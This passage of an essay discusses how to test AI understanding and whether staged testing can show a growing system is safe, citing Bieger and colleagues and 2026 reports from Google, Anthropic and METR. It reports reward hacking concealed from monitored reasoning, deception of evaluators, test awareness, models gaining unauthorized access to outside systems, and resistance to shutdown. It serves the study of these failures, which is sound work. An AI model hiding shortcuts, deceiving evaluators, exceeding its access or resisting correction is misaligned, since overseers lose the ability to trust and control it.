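Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions will reveal it. A person who can define a haiku correctly can almost certainly recognize one. If language models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a correct definition from a model is much weaker evidence of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call this illusion of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the elaborate facades of Potemkin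 villages. Their argument is a more precise version of the Reykjavik group's objection that evaluators can't assume machines resemble human test-takers.

Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, to generate examples, and to edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Their failure rate for classification was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Since guessing is wrong half the time, they misclassified about 27.5% of the examples.

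In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it and then recognized that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues also measured this kind of inconsistency directly by asking models, in a separate query, to classify examples they had produced. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on the same scale, and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of generation tasks and 52% of editing tasks, so inconsistency is unlikely to account for all the failures.

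These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may have very different failure rates. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people who know the definitions fail the same tasks. They argue from examples that people wouldn't make such mistakes, but without a human failure rate it is hard to tell how much of the 40% is due to the tasks being hard.

The results nevertheless support Bieger and Thórisson's advice not to rely on a single test. They also complicate the group's ranking of explanation as stronger evidence of understanding than prediction or goal achievement. Definitions were the easiest thing for these models to produce, and because a system can memorize them, they are a much weaker kind of explanation than tracing a particular output to the input that changed it.

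### Explaining its own behavior

Bieger and Thórisson distinguish a system's understanding of a phenomenon from people's understanding of the system's decisions. In the circuit test, the evaluator knows which input changed and can check the answer. When a system explains its own behavior, the evaluator has no known answer to check the explanation against, because the causes are inside the system.

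Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read this reasoning as a kind of explanation. But training can make it less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on the written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing training run and looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

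During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

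The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained useful evidence. But an evaluator who only counted mentions would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google could tell that it wasn't because it had also examined the solutions.

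The same problem could affect the ability to explain that Bieger and colleagues wanted systems to have. If developers train a system on evaluators' grades for its explanations, it may learn to explain its behavior in ways that evaluators like, whether or not the explanations are accurate.

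## Whether repeated testing can show that a growing system is safe

In the early 2010s, some writers feared that a roughly human-level AI might improve itself within days or even seconds, too fast for anyone to react. Some wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee its safety. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) replied that nobody can give such a guarantee, and that the best hope is to educate the system well, starting while it is still harmless. Their paper covers accidents and rebellion by the AI, but not deliberate misuse by people.

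Together with the 2016 evaluation paper, it yields an argument for developing AI in stages, though neither paper sets the argument out in this form:

1. Nobody can prove how a fallible learner will behave in a world it doesn't fully know.
2. Such a system starts out weak, with little knowledge and few resources.
3. Becoming dangerous takes more than one step, and developers can see it happening.
4. Between steps, developers can stop the system or correct it.
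5. Tests of robustness, adaptivity and understanding of values can show whether the system's behavior adapts while its core values hold.

Developers should therefore let the system grow a little, test it, and continue only as far as they are comfortable. The first four premises come from the 2015 paper and the fifth from the 2016 one.

### What proofs and tests can cover

Any real system has limited time, energy and knowledge, so it will make mistakes. Its behavior also depends on experiences that its designers can't foresee. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang conclude that even someone with the full source code couldn't predict its behavior far ahead.

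Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, raise three more objections to relying on proofs when a system can modify itself. A proof depends on assumptions about the world, which will always be incomplete. The search for changes that a system can prove beneficial may also be impossibly long. The third objection comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. A machine that accepts only successors whose reasoning it can prove sound would have to give each one a weaker logic than its own. Steunebrink and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers are looking for ways around this.

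All this rules out a complete guarantee, but some partial proofs are still useful. An engineer might prove that a cooking robot's gas valve closes whenever the smoke sensor triggers, whatever the robot has learned, provided the sensor and valve work. Steunebrink and colleagues accept that parts of a system may be suitable for formal verification. Anyone who relies on a test also has to assume that new kitchens will be enough like the test kitchens.

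Suppose the robot responds safely to smoke in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Showing in the same way that it fails less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 trials. If the robot then learns to deep-fry, interference from the new skill could damage its response to smoke, so the earlier passes would no longer show that its failure rate is low. Testing at every stage shortens the time between a change in the robot and the next test, but each new lesson could make the latest results out of date.

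### Noticing danger and stopping it

The assumption that a system starts out weak fits AERA and systems like it, since AERA began with a small "seed" of knowledge. It fits today's language models much less well. They learn most of what they know before anyone gives them a job, so they are already highly capable when evaluators first test the finished model. Developers can save and test earlier versions during training, which restores some of the stages. But the model grows between those versions by processing enormous amounts of data, and no teacher decides after each lesson whether to continue.

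The finished models still change in several ways. Developers retrain them, which can alter their behavior unintentionally. Many products store notes from past sessions and give them to the model later. Within a session, the model also responds to its context, which includes the conversation so far, documents and results from software tools. In Bieger's notation, all of these can change K. An evaluator who tests a new model with an empty memory therefore hasn't tested the system a customer will be using six months later.

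Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argue that even the most dramatic predictions don't involve an AI going from relatively harmless to existentially threatening in one step. They also think it should be easy to notice an early system radically improving itself, acquiring resources or learning harmful skills. But one of their examples involves a large step, in which a system could acquire vast knowledge once it has both the ability to read and internet access. A system with only one of these might pass every test, but that wouldn't show what would happen if it had both, so developers would need to test the combination in a closed environment first.

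Recent attempts to observe growth have had mixed results. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops Claude, assesses catastrophic risks from the models the company had as of July 15. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. One of the risks is that AI could speed up AI research. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, meaning they could no longer register further improvement.

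In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data. It says in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. Evaluators could see that the models were growing more capable, but it was harder to tell whether they had crossed a threshold the company had set in advance.

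A system might also hide what it can do. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang answer that an AI at the "baby" stage won't be capable of this, which is reasonable but covers only that stage. Steunebrink and colleagues therefore want regular tests before the system becomes too powerful or capable of deception. It is hard to know when a system has reached that point, because one that can deceive its evaluators may also be able to hide how well it can do so.

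Frequent early tests help somewhat. Suppose a system scores 30 on a reliable test of its ability to deceive, evaluators think it would need 60 to fool them, and it has never gained more than 5 points in a week. They would have about six weeks before its results became unreliable. They would have less time if the system began improving faster or could fool them with a score of 50. Current models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

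Even when a system hides nothing, people have to notice a problem before they can intervene. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the incidents in July. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January. The developers controlled these models and had complete records of their actions, but for months they missed their chance to intervene.

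### Understanding values and acting on them

A general-purpose system should change its behavior in a new situation but keep its core values. Bieger and colleagues worry that a more powerful system might "improve" by changing how it measures success. For example, a cooking robot could give itself a perfect record by counting any egg on a plate as an omelette. The researchers mention reasons to think that an intelligent enough system would try to protect its goals, but they want evidence that it succeeds.

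Protecting a system's goals is only good if the goals are right. A robot that protects a mistaken goal may resist correction, and the argument for staged development depends on people being able to correct the system. Steunebrink and colleagues therefore require that people can update the system's goals and constraints while it runs, and that the system can't rewrite the part that generates its subgoals.

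The conclusion of Bieger and colleagues' 2016 paper relies heavily on the claim that if a system understands people's values, we can be relatively confident that it will take the right considerations into account, even in situations nobody foresaw. This doesn't follow, because a con artist may understand a victim's values very well and use that understanding to take the victim's money. The group's four tests of understanding would have the same weakness if evaluators applied them to values. A system could predict what people will object to, explain why and construct new examples of it without being inclined to avoid it.

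Understanding is still necessary, since a robot that doesn't know people mind being burned can't reliably avoid burning them. In the workshop slides *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) more clearly distinguishes understanding ethics from adhering to it. He says that adherence requires understanding how chains of actions lead to violations, and that the aim is an AI that is "compelled to adhere" to ethical values throughout its life. To find out whether the AI adheres, evaluators have to watch what it does when breaking a rule would help it.

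### Small changes that developers can undo

Steunebrink and his co-authors propose experience-based AI, a kind of system whose growth would be easier to test. It stores its knowledge in very small pieces called granules and learns by adding, deleting and compressing them. Each change must be small, additive, tentative, rated over time and reversible.

Suppose the robot notices that eggs tend to set after three minutes in the pan. It adds a granule that predicts this, with very low confidence. At first the granule can only make predictions, which the robot compares with what happens. If the predictions are usually right, the granule's confidence rises and it can start to influence what the robot does. If they are usually wrong, the robot eventually deletes the granule before it has ever affected the robot's behavior. The robot thus judges a change by experience and doesn't have to prove in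 advance that it is an improvement.

A granule can be accurate and still lead to harm. "Turning the gas up heats the pan faster" would earn a high rating, but a robot in a hurry might act on it and start a fire. Many small changes can also combine into a large one. Steunebrink and colleagues recognize part of this problem by separating whether a change damages useful knowledge from whether it leads to actions that violate people's constraints. The ratings address the first question, and the researchers want a "test theory" to address the second.

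Their tests put the system under pressure. The robot might have to make an omelette in five minutes while a child stands next to the stove. It can meet the deadline only by reaching over the child with a hot pan, so the test shows whether it puts the task or the longer-term rule against hurting people first. Evaluators begin with situations where failure would do little harm. After each result, they decide whether to deploy the system, teach it more, correct the requirements they gave it or scrap it. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, describes this as a pedagogy that determines what to teach, in what order, and when to start over.

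Pressure tests come closer to measuring values than questions about values do. They also allow for a system that fails suddenly but safely, because a system that understands its situation should report falling confidence before it fails. But the 2016 paper presents no experiments with such tests, and the theory behind them was unfinished. Steunebrink argues that people can't control something much more powerful than they are, so the system's values have to stabilize before it can use force or persuasion to stop someone from pressing the off switch. He gives no way to measure whether they have stabilized, and a long run of passes might only mean that no test has applied enough pressure.

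Training a modern neural network usually changes many of its connections at once, so it is very unlike adding a granule. The stored notes that some language models use are more like granules. Each note is small, and a person can usually read or delete it. But a product may use a note without first checking whether it leads to good predictions.

### One task at a time beside a human

In 2018, Bieger and Thórisson asked instead what an AI system would need to work in air traffic control. Controllers have refined their procedures over many decades and don't accept any risk of a major error. A system that makes fewer mistakes than people on average may still be unacceptable if it could fail unpredictably. Bieger and Thórisson therefore rule out replacing the whole workflow at once. The AI would work beside a human controller and take over one task at a time, starting with arrival control, which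 keeps incoming aircraft moving efficiently and a safe distance apart.

They derived 19 requirements from this job:

| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Ways of learning | Learning from examples with correct answers, without feedback, from rewards and from teaching |
| Cumulative learning | Learning several tasks, learning from experience as it arrives, learning throughout its life, transferring knowledge and learning from very few examples |
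| Flexibility | Tasks that a user can switch off separately, awareness of its own limits, robustness to change, adapting to new specifications, growing through teaching alone, handling time, and inputs and outputs of varying size |
| Understandability | Readable knowledge, traceable decisions and parts small enough to verify |

Some safeguards would make staged testing more practical because they limit the harm from mistakes the tests miss, so the tests don't have to catch every one. If the AI starts spacing aircraft badly after a new lesson, the air traffic controller can switch it off for that task and take over. The AI also has to alert the controller when it has low confidence in a decision.

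However, two of the requirements are in tension. Transfer lets the AI use what it learned in one task to do another, but the more the tasks share, the harder it is to change or remove one without affecting the rest. An evaluator who approves arrival control would have to check it again when the AI learns to plan routes.

Bieger and Thórisson then judged eight approaches from their designs, without running them on air traffic control. They found that neural networks fail nearly all the requirements. They rated AERA and NARS highest. NARS is a reasoning system designed to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. They thought it met all the requirements or could be adapted to, although a graduate student would need about a year to learn it well enough. They considered AERA similarly promising but harder to use and less well documented.

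They had ties to both systems they judged. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues presented the design for AERA in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), and NARS was developed by Pei Wang, who wrote the "baby" paper with Bieger and Thórisson. The verdicts may still be right, but they need support from people with no connection to either system, and from tests of both systems on the job itself.

Some of the judgments about neural networks no longer hold. Bieger and Thórisson ruled out neural networks learning online from a single example. A language model can now use one example, or a new rule, as soon as it appears in the context. If the minimum distance between aircraft changes, an operator can tell the model in a sentence, though that doesn't ensure it will always apply the new distance. Language models also accept inputs of varying length, so a changing number of aircraft is no longer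 an obstacle in itself.

Bieger and Thórisson also said that a network would forget its first task after learning a second, and that nobody could adapt just one part of it. Forgetting remains a problem, but developers now routinely add abilities to a model while keeping most of the old ones. They can also train small add-on components and remove them later. The objection that networks are hard to understand has held up better. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a network, but they can't read its knowledge as a set of rules or verify it piece by piece.

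### How outside evaluators test models now

Current evaluations partly follow the staged approach, since evaluators test successive models and companies can delay a release. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few of its own tests, but relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

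Evaluators have also judged the risk that a model might act against its developers' intentions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

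This reassurance is close to the premise that a "baby" is harmless because it is weak. Both weaken as models become more capable, and evidence about the models' values and safeguards has to replace them. Jurkovic and colleagues based this review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it, though it made no redactions.

Evaluators have since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

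Evaluators embedded in a company like this can examine internal records and ask staff about them, so they can do much more white-box evaluation than an outsider with ten days of access. Readers still have to trust some of their conclusions without seeing all the evidence. In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

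Longer access also makes it easier to repeat an assessment. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for judging misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release. Company-wide assessments can cover models that a company uses internally before releasing them, or never releases. To follow learning in Bieger's sense, evaluators would also have to retest models in use, with the notes and documents those models have accumulated.
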